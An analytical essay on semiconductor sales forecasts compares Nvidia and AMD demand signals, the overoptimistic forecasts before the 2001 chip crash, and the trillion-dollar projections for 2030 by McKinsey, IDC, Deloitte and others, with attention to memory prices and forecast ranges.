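A seller's spending is better evidence of demand than its forecasts. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, and then to $390 billion by late October. Producing $740 billion of revenue at the 72% to 73% gross margin Kress expects would cost around $200 billion, so the commitments cover almost two years of production at next year's rate. Nvidia would lose a great deal if demand collapsed, as happened on a much smaller scale when the H20 lost its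 market. Part of the increase, though, reflects higher memory prices rather than more chips.

Price increases also inflate the growth forecast. An investor quoted by Gerut said that Nvidia had been raising its prices by about 15% to cover the cost of memory. If that applied to everything Nvidia sells, revenue growth of 75% would mean only about 52% more product.

Order books have a further weakness in a shortage. Huang said in August that demand was growing much faster than 70% but that supply allowed Nvidia to "confidently deliver 70%". The forecast therefore mostly measures what Nvidia's suppliers can make. It doesn't show how far demand exceeds supply, and it gives little indication of how many customers would still want the chips once they were easy to get. AMD's optimism has a similar basis. In December 2025 AMD (2025) told a Barclays conference that customers said they were short of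 computing power and could support more applications if they had more. Customers who fear a shortage have good reason to tell a supplier so. Nvidia also helps finance some of its customers, so part of the demand for its chips depends on its own money.

AMD did not foresee the rise in demand for server CPUs, despite having good access to customers. Su said in August that supply had been tight "because much of this demand was unforecast."

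The sellers' incentives depend on how far ahead they are forecasting. Investors punish a company that misses its guidance for the next quarter or year, so executives tend to promise less than they expect. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2023 that Su was "sandbagging" by forecasting only $2 billion of AI chip sales for 2024. AMD later expected more than $5 billion, according to Creative Strategies' *AMD's Data Center Surge*. Nvidia's small underestimates fit this pattern.

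A market forecast for 2030 carries much less risk because AMD will probably have replaced it several times by then. A larger forecast also makes the market share AMD hopes to win worth more. In 2025, AMD told investors that it saw a clear path to a double-digit share of the data center AI market. A tenth of $1.4 trillion is $140 billion a year, more than three times the AI GPU sales AMD expects in 2027.

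That incentive hasn't produced overestimates yet, since even the AMD forecasts that looked extravagant in 2023 were too low for 2025. But all these forecasts were made while demand was rising, when even sellers who exaggerated would have guessed too low. Their record is a good reason to trust Nvidia's guidance for the next few quarters, when its orders and suppliers largely determine what it can sell, but it is much weaker evidence about 2030, because customers can stop ordering long before then.

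## Forecasts made in the 1990s and 2000, and the fall in chip sales in 2001

In November 2000, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) forecast that chip sales would grow 22% in 2001, to $249 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SIA says chip market on target to exceed $200B mark in 2000* (2000). Customers cut their orders instead, and sales fell 32% to $139 billion, so the forecast was 79% too high. The long-range forecasts made in the 1990s and 2000s can all be checked now, unlike those for 2030.

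### The forecasts for 2000

In October 1995, Gene Norrett, who ran chip research at the market research firm Dataquest (later part of Gartner), told the firm's annual semiconductor conference that chip sales would reach $330 billion in 2000. "Believe me this forecast will happen," he said. Dataquest had forecast $240 billion at the start of the year and had raised that to $275 billion by July, when it held the event recorded in *SEMICON/West Seminar* (1995).

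The table compares forecasts for 2000 with actual chip sales. Dataquest counted $222 billion of sales that year, according to the South China Morning Post (2002), while WSTS counted $204 billion. The table compares Dataquest's forecasts with Dataquest's own figure and all other forecasts with the WSTS figure.

| Published | Forecaster | Horizon (years) | Forecast for 2000 ($ billion) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
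| About 1994 | Dauvin | 6 to 7 | 200 | −2% |
| Early 1995 | Dataquest | nearly 6 | 240 | +8% |
| July 1995 | Dataquest | 5.5 | 275 | +24% |
| October 1995 | Dataquest | 5.2 | 330 | +49% |
| November 1995 | Texas Instruments | 5.1 | 300 | +47% |
| October 1996 | Dataquest | 4.2 | 300 | +35% |

Dataquest's forecasts became less accurate during 1995, even as the target year came closer. Memory chips were in short supply, and average DRAM prices had more than tripled over several years. Norrett expected the shortage of the newest DRAM chips to last through 1997 and predicted no bust for at least three years. He also thought the industry needed about 200 new factories by 2000. Don Brooks, then the chief executive of TSMC, had told him there would be a glut in 1997, but Norrett told the audience not to bet on it.

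The glut came in 1996, a year earlier than Brooks had predicted. The Los Angeles Times' *TECHNOLOGY* (1996) reports that in April Dataquest cut its growth forecast for the year from 22% to 7.6%, citing excess inventories and falling memory prices. Sales fell 9% that year. The head of Dataquest's parent company told its next conference that the DRAM business had shrunk by 70% in nine months, according to Dataquest's *$300 Billion Challenge* (1996).

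Much of the error in the 1995 forecasts came from starting in a boom year. A long-range forecast usually has the form:

Forecast = latest yearly sales × (1 + growth rate)^years

A forecast that applies a constant growth rate to an unusually high sales figure will be too high by the same proportion in every later year. Jean-Philippe Dauvin, an economist at the European chipmaker SGS-Thomson, expected growth of 13.5% a year, below the 15.5% average of the previous 30 years, according to Tech Monitor. Growth at that rate from 1993 sales of $77 billion gives $187 billion for 2000, which is 9% too low, while growth from 1995 sales of $144 billion gives $271 billion, which is 33% too high. The estimate based on 1993 was close partly because 2000 was a boom year. The same calculation would have been 53% too high for 2001.

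Texas Instruments' *Turning up the volume* (1995) forecast that annual chip sales would reach $300 billion by 2000 "if present trends continue". The trends did not continue, and annual sales first passed $300 billion in 2013, according to Connector Supplier.

Some people who recognized that downturns would recur still made optimistic forecasts. Wilfred Corrigan, chief executive of the chipmaker LSI Logic, said at the 1996 conference that several years of 30% growth had created an illusion that downturns were over. In the same speech he predicted that there wouldn't be another down year until the next century, but sales fell 8% in 1998. In November 2000 he presented the SIA's forecast and said he expected sales to be substantially higher in the coming years.

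### The forecasts for 2001 to 2003

The SIA expected chip sales to grow 22% in 2001, 10% in 2002 and 17% in 2003, according to LabOnline's *Industry Forecasts Tipping Global Chip Market to Hit $300 billion by 2003* (2000). WSTS expected growth of 20.3%, 11.1% and 10.4% for the same years, according to Computable (2000). The WSTS dollar figures below come from applying those rates to actual sales in 2000.

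| Year | SIA forecast ($ billion) | WSTS forecast ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) | SIA error | WSTS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 249 | 246 | 139 | +79% | +77% |
| 2002 | 274 | 273 | 141 | +95% | +94% |
| 2003 | 319 | 302 | 166 | +92% | +81% |

Dataquest's forecast for 2001 was further off, at $295 billion, nearly double the $152 billion it later counted. Its analysts had rejected the comparison with 1995, saying that business conditions would not change in 2001 as they had in 1996, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry Revenue Set to Eclipse $231.6 Billion in 2000* (2000). They expected new factories to cause a downturn, but not until 2003.

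The forecasters also reacted slowly once sales had started falling. Dataquest had cut its 2001 forecast four times by May, to $188 billion, which was still 24% too high. In June, according to The Register's *Chip sales to fall 14% in 2001* (2001), WSTS expected $177 billion, which was 27% too high.

Dataquest cut its forecast for 2001 by $107 billion but hardly changed its forecast for 2004, because it assumed a steep recovery. In October 2000 it had expected sales of $339.5 billion in 2004. The growth rates in Semiconductor Business News' *Worldwide chip sales to fall 17% in 2001, says Dataquest* (2001) imply about $347 billion, if they apply to the whole chip market. Actual sales in 2004 were $213 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global semiconductor sales hit record $213 billion*.

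### How the boom turned into a fall

Sales of networking equipment drove much of the growth in 2000. New telephone and internet carriers were building networks with borrowed money, some of it lent by the equipment makers. Lucent, a large American supplier, had committed about $8 billion in credit to its customers, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. A supplier that lends this way can report a sale before the customer has earned anything to pay for it, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses both the loan and future orders. Carriers found it much harder to raise money after technology shares fell in 2000, and Winstar, which Lucent had financed, went bankrupt in April 2001.

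Chips were scarce during the boom, so buyers ordered more than they needed. A company that needs 100 chips and expects to get half of what it asks for will order 200, or order 100 from each of two distributors and plan to cancel one order. Cisco, the leading maker of internet routers, relied on several contract manufacturers that competed for the same parts, so a chipmaker could receive several orders for one set of routers. Cisco also made advance commitments to buy scarce parts, and in the spring of 2001 it wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory, about a tenth of its annual sales.

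Inventories make the fall in orders much larger than the fall in use. Suppose equipment makers use 100 chips a month and normally keep one month's supply in stock. When chips become scarce, they decide to hold two months' supply, so they buy 120 a month for five months. Then their own sales drop by 10%. They now use 90 chips a month and want only 90 in stock, but they have 200. If they work off the extra 110 over five months, they buy 68 chips a month, 43% fewer than the 120 they were buying before, even though their use has fallen only 10%.

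Factories that chipmakers had started building during the boom were opening at the same time, which pushed prices down further. Vision Systems Design's *SIA forecasts chip market to total $218 billion in 2004* (2001), which reported the SIA's next annual forecast, attributed the fall in sales to the inventory built up in 2000 and weak demand for equipment in 2001.

### Why forecasters missed it

Forecasters treated orders as a measure of demand. They commonly used the book-to-bill ratio, which divides new orders by shipments. In September 1995 it was 1.11, meaning $111 of new orders for every $100 shipped, and Texas Instruments cited it as a sign of strength. Norrett similarly pointed out that the industry's backlog had not fallen in any quarter since late 1991. But the book-to-bill ratio includes duplicate orders, so it looks strongest when buyers most fear a shortage.

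In 2000, WSTS said DRAM prices had been falling since mid-year because sales of phones and PCs had disappointed, but it still forecast 20% growth. By the time the SIA published its results for 2000, it had dropped its own forecast of 22% growth because of the "inventory overhang", according to Semiconductor Digest's *2000 was a banner year for the semiconductor industry, SIA reports*.

Long booms also seem to persuade people that the cycle itself has changed. In July 1995, months before a fall in chip sales, a Dataquest analyst asked whether it was time to call the silicon cycle dead and decided it was "not quite dead". The siliconindia article *The End of Cyclicality?* raised the same question in August 2000, again months before a fall.

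CIOL's *Gazing into the crystal ball, it's big business* gives a less charitable explanation, that research firms sell forecasts to companies that want to show growth in their presentations. That may explain some of Dataquest's optimism, but it can't be the main reason, because WSTS was almost as wrong and doesn't depend on selling forecasts to such clients.

Recognizing the problem doesn't solve it, either. In July 2022 a Reuters reporter compared the hoarding of chips to the hoarding of toilet paper, in an article that TechInsights says was the most read on Reuters that day. Most forecasters still took months to cut their forecasts.

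### Forecasts that came due later

One crash could give a misleading impression of long-range forecasts, so the next table covers the SIA's autumn forecasts through 2008. A WSTS forecast fills the gap in 2003. The horizon is about 14 months for "next year", the calendar year after publication, and about 38 months for the third year.

The forecasts come from the reports on 2000 and 2001 above and from the Los Angeles Times' *TECHNOLOGY* (1993), InternetNews' *Semi-Good News for Semiconductor Market* (2002), WSTS (2003), Circuits Assembly (2004), Semiconductor Digest's *SIA releases annual global semiconductor sales forecast* (2005) and *SIA tweaks down chip sales forecast* (2006), CIOL for 2007, and Digital TV News' *SIA Forecast* (2008).

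| Published | Error, next year | Error, second year | Third-year forecast ($ billion) | Third-year outcome ($ billion) | Error, third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | – | – | over 100 (1996) | 132 | about −24% |
| 2000 | +79% | +95% | 319 (2003) | 166 | +92% |
| 2001 | +6% | +8% | 218 (2004) | 213 | +2% |
| 2002 | +2% | −3% | 206 (2005) | 227 | −9% |
| 2003 (WSTS) | −10% | −5% | 215 (2006) | 248 | −13% |
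| 2004 | −6% | −8% | 259 (2007) | 256 | +1% |
| 2005 | – | – | 309 (2008) | 249 | +24% |
| 2006 | +7% | +22% | 321 (2009) | 226 | +42% |
| 2007 | +11% | +31% | 322 (2010) | 298 | +8% |
| 2008 | +9% | −11% | 285 (2011) | 300 | −5% |

Six of the ten third-year forecasts were too high and four were too low. The average error was +12%, or +3% without the forecast from 2000. Among the seven other forecasts with figures for all three years, the average absolute error was 7% one year ahead, 13% two years ahead and 11% three years ahead. In this small sample, accuracy fell between the first and second years but not between the second and third.

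Whether forecasts were too high or too low depended on recent experience. After the crash, forecasters became too cautious. In October 2002, WSTS (2002) expected sales in 2005 to be slightly below the 2000 peak, but actual sales were 11% above that peak. By the middle of the decade, confidence had returned. Gartner's Dataquest unit expected milder cycles and more than $300 billion of sales in 2008, according to siliconindia's *Historical Trends*, but sales that year were $249 billion. The financial crisis, which chip analysts could hardly have predicted, explains much of that error and most of the next one.

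The SIA's forecast for 2001 was 1.79 times actual sales, or 79% too high. Sales in 2026 are on course to be 1.85 times what WSTS forecast in December 2025, which would make that forecast 46% too low. The recent miss would be smaller as a percentage but slightly larger as a ratio. Percentage errors make high forecasts look worse than low ones, because a forecast can be more than 100% too high but never more than 100% too low. Forecasts have been too high more often than too low, but they can miss by about as much in a boom as in a crash.

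### Comparing the AI boom with 2000

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, made the best-known case for comparing the AI boom with the dot-com boom. He called Nvidia the Cisco of this boom, a profitable supplier at the center of an industry that was building far too much capacity. A month earlier, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had said that the highly valued AI companies differ from those of the dot-com years because they have earnings.

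Powell's point is strongest for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which pay for most of their chips out of profits from other businesses. Many of the carriers that bought networking equipment in 2000 had never made a profit. Burry replies that the leading companies of 1999, including Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, were also very profitable, and a glut followed anyway. Profits make a sudden halt in buying less likely, since a buyer with cash can keep going when lenders get nervous. But Nvidia's customers are coming to rely somewhat more on outside money, as Lucent's did. The big buyers have started borrowing (Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025), and Nvidia expects a growing share of its sales to come from the AI labs, which depend on outside investors.

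Supplier financing has also returned, mostly as investment rather than loans. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. AMD offered OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares, at a cent each, as OpenAI bought AMD's chips. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against Enron, compared Nvidia's deals with Lucent's and objected that Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so that they could order its chips. In November, Nvidia told analysts that it did not rely on vendor financing to grow and that its investments were small compared with its revenue.

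Nvidia has the stronger argument on size. The full $100 billion, which it planned to spread over several years, would be about a quarter of its revenue in the current fiscal year. As a shareholder, Nvidia also can't demand repayment, so its money is less likely than Lucent's loans to push a struggling customer into bankruptcy. But Chanos is right that the deals make orders weaker evidence of demand, because the seller helped pay for them.

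Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments to its own suppliers, nearly a year's revenue, may be the larger risk. If Nvidia wrote off a tenth of that, it would lose $39 billion, or 9% of a year's revenue, close to the proportion that Cisco lost in 2001.

Another common reply to the comparison is that AI chips are used as soon as they arrive, while most of the fiber that carriers laid around 2000 went unused for years. This is mostly true, although Microsoft had chips waiting for electricity. Customers have generally said they were short of computing power, so there are probably fewer unused AI chips in warehouses than there were networking chips in 2000. There could still be a glut. If demand for computing stopped growing, cloud companies could serve it with the GPUs they already had, and orders for new ones would collapse even if there were no unused chips in storage.

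The memory market in 2026 looks more like that of 1995 than that of 2000. In 1995, as in 2026, a shortage raised DRAM prices, which inflated total chip sales, and buyers stocked up. WSTS expects memory to bring in 57% of chip revenue in 2026, up from about 31% in 2000 by Dataquest's count. If memory revenue then fell by half and nothing else changed, total chip sales would fall by 28%, nearly as much as in 2001.

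A 32% drop from $1,803 billion would leave sales at about $1,230 billion, still 54% more than in 2025. The 2001 crash, by contrast, took sales below their 1999 level. The companies hurt most would be those that had built or borrowed expecting 2026 sales to last.

In both earlier cases, DRAM prices began to fall before total sales did, though order books showed no early sign of the decline. Norrett mentioned changes in spot prices, the prices for immediate delivery, in the same speech as his $330 billion forecast, and WSTS reported falling prices alongside its forecast of 20% growth. In December 2026 WSTS still expected memory revenue to rise by almost half in 2027. A sustained fall in DRAM prices would be an early sign that this forecast, too, was made at the peak of a boom.

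## The trillion-dollar forecasts for 2030

Chip sales have already passed several forecasts for 2030. McKinsey forecast in April 2022 that the industry would reach $1 trillion a year by 2030, and WSTS now expects $1.8 trillion in 2026 and $2.6 trillion in 2027. Read as a milestone, McKinsey's forecast came true four years early, but for it to be right as an estimate of sales in 2030, sales would have to fall 62% from the 2027 forecast.

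### McKinsey's forecast of 2022

McKinsey's *The semiconductor decade* started from 2021 sales of about $600 billion and expected growth of 6% to 8% a year. The analysts worked through the market segment by segment, as two of them explain (Burkacky and Lehmann, in *Why semiconductors are about to be a trillion-dollar industry*). A forecast of this kind generally rests on a simple product:

Chip sales to an end market = products sold × value of chips in each product

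For cars, McKinsey expected the second factor to account for most of the growth in chip demand. It estimated that a largely self-driving electric car would contain about $4,000 of chips in 2030, compared with $500 for a gasoline car with basic driver assistance. Carmakers bought 8% of all chips in 2021, or $48 billion, which is about $600 for each of the roughly 80 million vehicles they made. McKinsey thought their demand could triple by 2030. If they made 90 million vehicles that year, the average would have to rise to about $1,600. That would require a rapid change in what people drive, although cars with $4,000 of chips wouldn't have to dominate the market, since many models fall between the two examples.

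McKinsey expected the automotive segment to triple in nine years, growing 13% a year, faster than any other segment. It forecast growth of only 4% to 6% a year for computing and data storage, even with more AI servers. Wireless would grow as buyers in emerging markets moved to better smartphones. These three segments would provide about 70% of the industry's growth.

Growth of 6% a year from $600 billion gives $1.01 trillion in 2030, and 8% gives $1.2 trillion, so the headline figure was at the bottom of McKinsey's own range. The forecast also assumed that prices would rise about 2% a year and that supply and demand would return to balance. As a check, McKinsey inferred from the share prices of 48 chip companies that investors expected revenue to grow 6% to 10% a year. This was weak confirmation, because investors in early 2022 were looking at the same boom as McKinsey.

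The table compares steady growth of 7% a year, starting from WSTS's 2021 total of $556 billion, with what happened.

| Year | 7% growth ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 595 | 574 | +4% |
| 2023 | 637 | 527 | +21% |
| 2024 | 681 | 631 | +8% |
| 2025 | 729 | 796 | −8% |
| 2026 | 780 | 1,803 (estimate) | −57% |
| 2030 | 1,022 | – | – |

McKinsey's forecast looked too high for three years and slightly too low in the fourth. In early 2024, it would have seemed too high.

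In *Will the Semiconductor Industry Reach $1T by 2030?*, McLellan (2022) objected that McKinsey's forecast assumed the industry was no longer cyclical. He also summarized a talk by Michael Yang of Omdia, who thought sales could reach $1 trillion but doubted the $1.2 trillion that some analysts expected. Companies had announced more than 80 new factories, partly because every region wanted its own, and Yang feared a glut. He expected a dip within 12 to 36 months and thought that, if it came, sales would probably not reach $1 trillion by 2030.

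Sales fell 8% the next year, but by 2024 they had passed their earlier peak. Yang correctly predicted the downturn but overestimated how much it would matter to a forecast eight years ahead. He was closer than McKinsey on where growth would come from, since he expected the largest cloud companies' share of the market to rise from 14.5% to 22%. But he expected the share from cars to rise almost as high, from 11.5% to 20%.

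The trillion-dollar figure remained the common forecast for years. In early 2025, Yole Group's *$1 Trillion by 2030* described the industry as on track to reach it, growing 6.8% a year from $672 billion in 2024. PwC's *Semiconductor and beyond* gave the same total.

### The wider count of January 2026

In January 2026 McKinsey published a forecast of $1.6 trillion for 2030. Part of the increase came from counting more of the industry. The usual totals rely on chip sales, so they miss much of the value of chips that companies design for themselves. McKinsey made four changes:

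- **Device makers' own chips.** Apple designs the processors in its phones, and most estimates count only what it pays for their manufacture. McKinsey added the profit an outside supplier would have made. If Apple pays $50 for a processor and a supplier would keep half the selling price, McKinsey counts $100. These chips came to $52 billion in 2024.
- **Cloud companies' own chips.** McKinsey estimated their value from what the companies spend on designing and making them, for a total of $25 billion.
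- **Full packages.** It credited a company such as Nvidia with the whole package, including the HBM, and did not subtract anything for software.
- **Chinese companies.** It supplemented their reported revenue with estimates based on factory capacity, and reached $93 billion.

Everyone else accounted for $604 billion, which brought McKinsey's estimate of the 2024 market to about $775 billion. Other estimates for that year ranged from $630 billion to $680 billion. McKinsey may have counted some HBM twice, because it doesn't say whether it subtracted the HBM it had credited to Nvidia from the memory makers' sales. It valued all memory at $220 billion in 2024, while WSTS (2025) put it at $166 billion.

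van Gerven (2026), in *Rethinking the chip market pushes 2030 estimate to $1.6T*, presents the new figure as the result of a fundamentally different way of measuring the market. That describes the method well, but it accounts for only about a third of the increase. Other forecasters expected growth from about $655 billion in 2024 to $1,050 billion in 2030, taking the middle of the ranges that McKinsey cites. The same growth from $775 billion would give about $1,240 billion. The remaining $360 billion comes from McKinsey's faster growth rate of 13% a year.

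By then McKinsey had also changed its view of the leading segment. It expected computing and data storage to grow from $350 billion to $810 billion, accounting for more than half of the total increase. The large error in its 2022 forecast was in computing. The automotive segment, at $75 billion in 2024, had grown roughly in line with that forecast, at least on this wider count.

McKinsey's scenarios ranged from $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion, with a base case of $1.6 trillion, and differed mainly in how quickly people and companies would adopt AI. McKinsey also gave a narrower range of $1.5 trillion to $1.8 trillion alongside its headline figure.

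### Later forecasts

In early 2026, Deloitte wrote that annual chip sales of $2 trillion "seem likely by 2036", even if growth slows. Reaching that level would require growth of 7.4% a year from the $975 billion that WSTS then forecast for 2026, or about 1% a year from the current estimate for 2026. In April, IDC forecast sales of $1.75 trillion for 2030, which implies growth of 8% a year after 2026.

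Deloitte's and IDC's growth rates are both within the 6% to 8% that McKinsey used in 2022. Their totals are higher mostly because they started from a higher point. The same method made the 1995 forecasts too high, but it made these forecasts too low because sales kept rising in 2026 after each one came out.

Forecasts then rose quickly. In May, TSMC raised its 2030 figure from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, according to index.vn's *TSMC raises global chip market forecast to $1.5 trillion*. In August, Focus Taiwan's *Global chip market to exceed US$2 trillion by 2030* (2026) reported that a SEMI executive expected more than $2 trillion. In September, Bank of America raised its forecast from $2.7 trillion to $3.2 trillion, according to 金融界's *美银重磅上调预测：2030年美国半导体市场规模接近翻倍至3.2万亿美元* (2026). The article calls this the American market, but the bank's $1.7 trillion figure for 2026 fits only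 the world total.

McKinsey raised its 2030 forecast in the autumn to $2.3 trillion, with a range of $1.7 trillion to $2.6 trillion (李, in *麦肯锡上调2030年半导体预测44%至2.3万亿美元，出货量几乎没变、全靠DRAM涨6倍*). The table shows how far sales would have to rise or fall from WSTS's 2027 forecast of $2.599 trillion to match each 2030 forecast.

| Forecast for 2030 | Amount ($ billion) | Change needed from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
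| McKinsey, April 2022 | 1,000 | −62% |
| TSMC, May 2026 | over 1,500 | up to −42% |
| McKinsey, January 2026 | 1,600 | −38% |
| IDC, April 2026 | 1,750 | −33% |
| SEMI, August 2026 | over 2,000 | up to −23% |
| McKinsey, autumn 2026 | 2,300 | −12% |
| Bank of America, September 2026 | 3,200 | +23% |

For McKinsey's two 2026 forecasts to come true, sales would have to fall by more than the table shows, because McKinsey includes more in its totals than WSTS does. Bank of America is the only forecaster in the table that clearly expects the industry to sell more in 2030 than WSTS expects it to sell next year.

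### What went wrong in each forecast

A forecast can set too early a date for its total, name the wrong leading segment or assume the wrong prices, and it can make one of these mistakes without the others. The figure to compare with the last column is WSTS's current forecast of $1,023 billion in memory sales for 2026.

| Forecast | Timing | Leading segment | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2022 | Sales passed $1 trillion four years early | Expected cars to grow fastest | Prices of all chips to rise 2% a year |
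| McKinsey, January 2026 | Sales on course to reach the highest scenario four years early | Right about computing | About $475 billion in 2030 |
| IDC, April 2026 | Sales on course to pass the total four years early | Right about data centers | $595 billion in 2026 |
| Deloitte, early 2026 | Sales on course to pass the total nine years early | Right about AI | About $200 billion in 2026 |

Even without the memory shortage, McKinsey's 2022 forecast would have put the trillion-dollar market too late. At 2025 memory prices, the 2026 market would still be about $1,045 billion, by the rough calculation used earlier for the WSTS forecast. The cause was data centers, which IDC expects to buy $477 billion of chips in 2026. That is more than the $400 billion of growth that McKinsey expected from all segments combined over nine years.

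High memory prices have hurt the phone market, another of McKinsey's leading segments, and IDC expects chip sales for mobile devices to fall in 2026. IDC also expects a weak year for cars because of tariffs, interest rates and energy prices.

The January 2026 forecast failed mostly because of memory. From $1,045 billion in 2026, sales would have needed to grow 11% a year to reach $1.6 trillion in 2030, which would have seemed reasonable. McKinsey attributed 31% of the industry's growth, or about $255 billion, to memory, which implies memory sales of roughly $475 billion in 2030. Memory sales in 2026 are already more than twice that. IDC also underestimated memory, even though much of the price rise had already happened by the time of its forecast. Memory accounts for 83% of the gap between IDC's 2026 total and WSTS's latest estimate.

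李 reports that McKinsey expects the number of wafers to grow about 7% a year, almost the same as before. At that rate, revenue per wafer grows nearly 6% a year if total revenue grows 13%, and 11% if total revenue grows 19%. The extra $700 billion in McKinsey's revised forecast therefore comes from higher prices and a shift to more valuable chips.

Prices are also rising outside memory. Foundry prices used to fall as a process aged, by about 10% a year for 28-nm wafers, but prices for 3-nm and 5-nm wafers are rising by 2% or more a year. McKinsey now expects the most advanced processors to add $710 billion by 2030 and memory to add $560 billion. *Chip revenue heads to US$2.4 trillion on price, not volume, Yole says* (Chen, 2026) describes a more extreme forecast, in which revenue almost quadruples by 2031 while the industry ships barely more silicon. Growth of 7% a year would mean 40% more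 wafers in five years, so McKinsey and Yole agree about prices but disagree about how much factories will produce.

A chip market that doubles in value needs twice the factory capacity if companies are shipping twice as many wafers, but no extra capacity if only prices have risen. If a government plans new factories in response to higher prices, the added capacity may bring those prices back down.

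### A wrong path to the right end point

IDC was far too low for 2026 and looks certain to be too low for 2027, but its forecast for 2030 could still be right. If sales fell by a third from WSTS's 2027 forecast, the total would be:

$2,599 billion × 2/3 = $1,733 billion

That is 1% below IDC's $1,750 billion. Sales fell almost as much in 2001 alone, and a fall of this size spread over three years would mean declines of about 12% a year. IDC's sales total for 2025 was 6% higher than WSTS's, so on a matching basis the fall would have to be about 36%.

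A fall in memory sales could account for the entire drop from $2,600 billion in 2027 to $1,750 billion in 2030. IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026) reports that memory and logic sales should each grow about 50% in 2027, which puts memory at about $1,530 billion and everything else at $1,070 billion. If everything else then stopped growing, memory sales would have to fall 56% by 2030. If everything else grew 8% a year, memory sales would have to fall 74%, which would still leave them about 75% higher than in 2025.

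The drop to IDC's figure would be smaller if WSTS's forecast for 2027 is too high. In August, Gartner forecast $1,940 billion for that year, and IDC's figure is only 10% below that. But Gartner made its forecast before the latest price rises.

There are good reasons to expect memory prices to fall before 2030. 李 reports that McKinsey expects supply to start catching up around 2027 and prices then to fall part of the way back. Adding McKinsey's forecast increase of $560 billion to 2025 sales gives memory revenue of roughly $800 billion in 2030, about half of what WSTS expects in 2027. McKinsey's $2.3 trillion forecast therefore already allows for a large fall. Bank of America expects memory makers to spend $85 billion on DRAM equipment in 2027, up from $61 billion in 2026, according to 金融界. The same article cites a TrendForce estimate that memory could take 68% of the largest cloud companies'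 capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026, which would give those companies a strong reason to use less of it.

Demand for AI chips could weaken too. Deloitte considers the 2026 numbers solid because customers have already ordered the chips, but thinks 2027 and 2028 could be very different. AI may take longer to earn back its cost. Deloitte cites an estimate that data centers will need 92 more gigawatts of power by 2027, which the grid may not be able to supply. Buyers could need fewer chips if chips or models become much more efficient, and cheaper competitors could force down prices.

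Even if IDC's forecast for 2030 proves right, its path to that figure was badly wrong. Steady growth from its 2026 figure to $1,750 billion in 2030 gives total sales of about $7.6 trillion over the five years. If sales instead follow WSTS's forecast through 2027, fall by a third in 2028 and stay at that level, they would reach almost the same figure in 2030, but the five-year total would be $9.6 trillion, or $2 trillion more.

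Whether a forecast's 2030 figure or the path to it matters more depends on the decision. A government subsidizing a plant that opens in 2030 mostly needs the 2030 figure, but a memory maker that borrows in 2027 to build for a $2.6 trillion market needs the path, because its plant would open while the market was shrinking.

### What the ranges are good for

McKinsey's ranges have been narrow compared with past forecasting errors. The highest of its January 2026 scenarios was 64% above the lowest, while semiconductor sales in 2026 are on course to be 85% above what WSTS forecast 13 months earlier. By autumn, McKinsey's base case was $500 billion above the highest of its January scenarios.

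The old range also extended much further below the base case than above it, with the lowest scenario 31% below and the highest 13% above. The new range has nearly the same shape but is proportionally narrower, with its top 53% above its bottom. Forecasters would normally widen a range after the previous one had failed within a year.

For the ten three-year industry forecasts from 1993 to 2008, outcomes ranged from 52% to 132% of the forecast. Applying those errors to the $2.3 trillion forecast gives a range of $1.2 trillion to $3.0 trillion. That range may be too narrow. If the next error followed the same pattern as the earlier ten, each of the eleven would be equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the next one would have about a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range. The 2030 forecast also looks more than three years ahead, and the sample doesn't include a year like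 2026.

Part of the problem is that McKinsey's scenarios varied the pace of AI adoption, but a shortage can quadruple the price of memory even if adoption is close to the base case. McKinsey also tested its range against factory capacity, companies' revenue projections and their investment plans. Capacity and investment are useful for estimating how many chips the industry can make, but much less useful for estimating what buyers will pay.

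McKinsey attached no probabilities to its scenarios, so readers can't judge whether its range was well calibrated. If a forecaster gives many ranges and says each has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, readers can later check whether about 80% of them did. A result outside McKinsey's range shows that the scenarios left something out, but not whether McKinsey thought such a result unlikely.

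Scenarios without probabilities can still be useful for testing a plan. Suppose a new factory would earn $3 billion a year in the base case and lose $2 billion a year in the low case. The scenarios don't say whether to build it, but they do give the break-even probability:

3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 60%

If these are the only two possibilities, the factory is worth building as long as the chance of the low case is below 60%. A company may be able to judge whether the chance is below 60% without estimating the exact probability. But if it couldn't survive several years of losses, the low case is a reason to build something smaller, however unlikely it seems.
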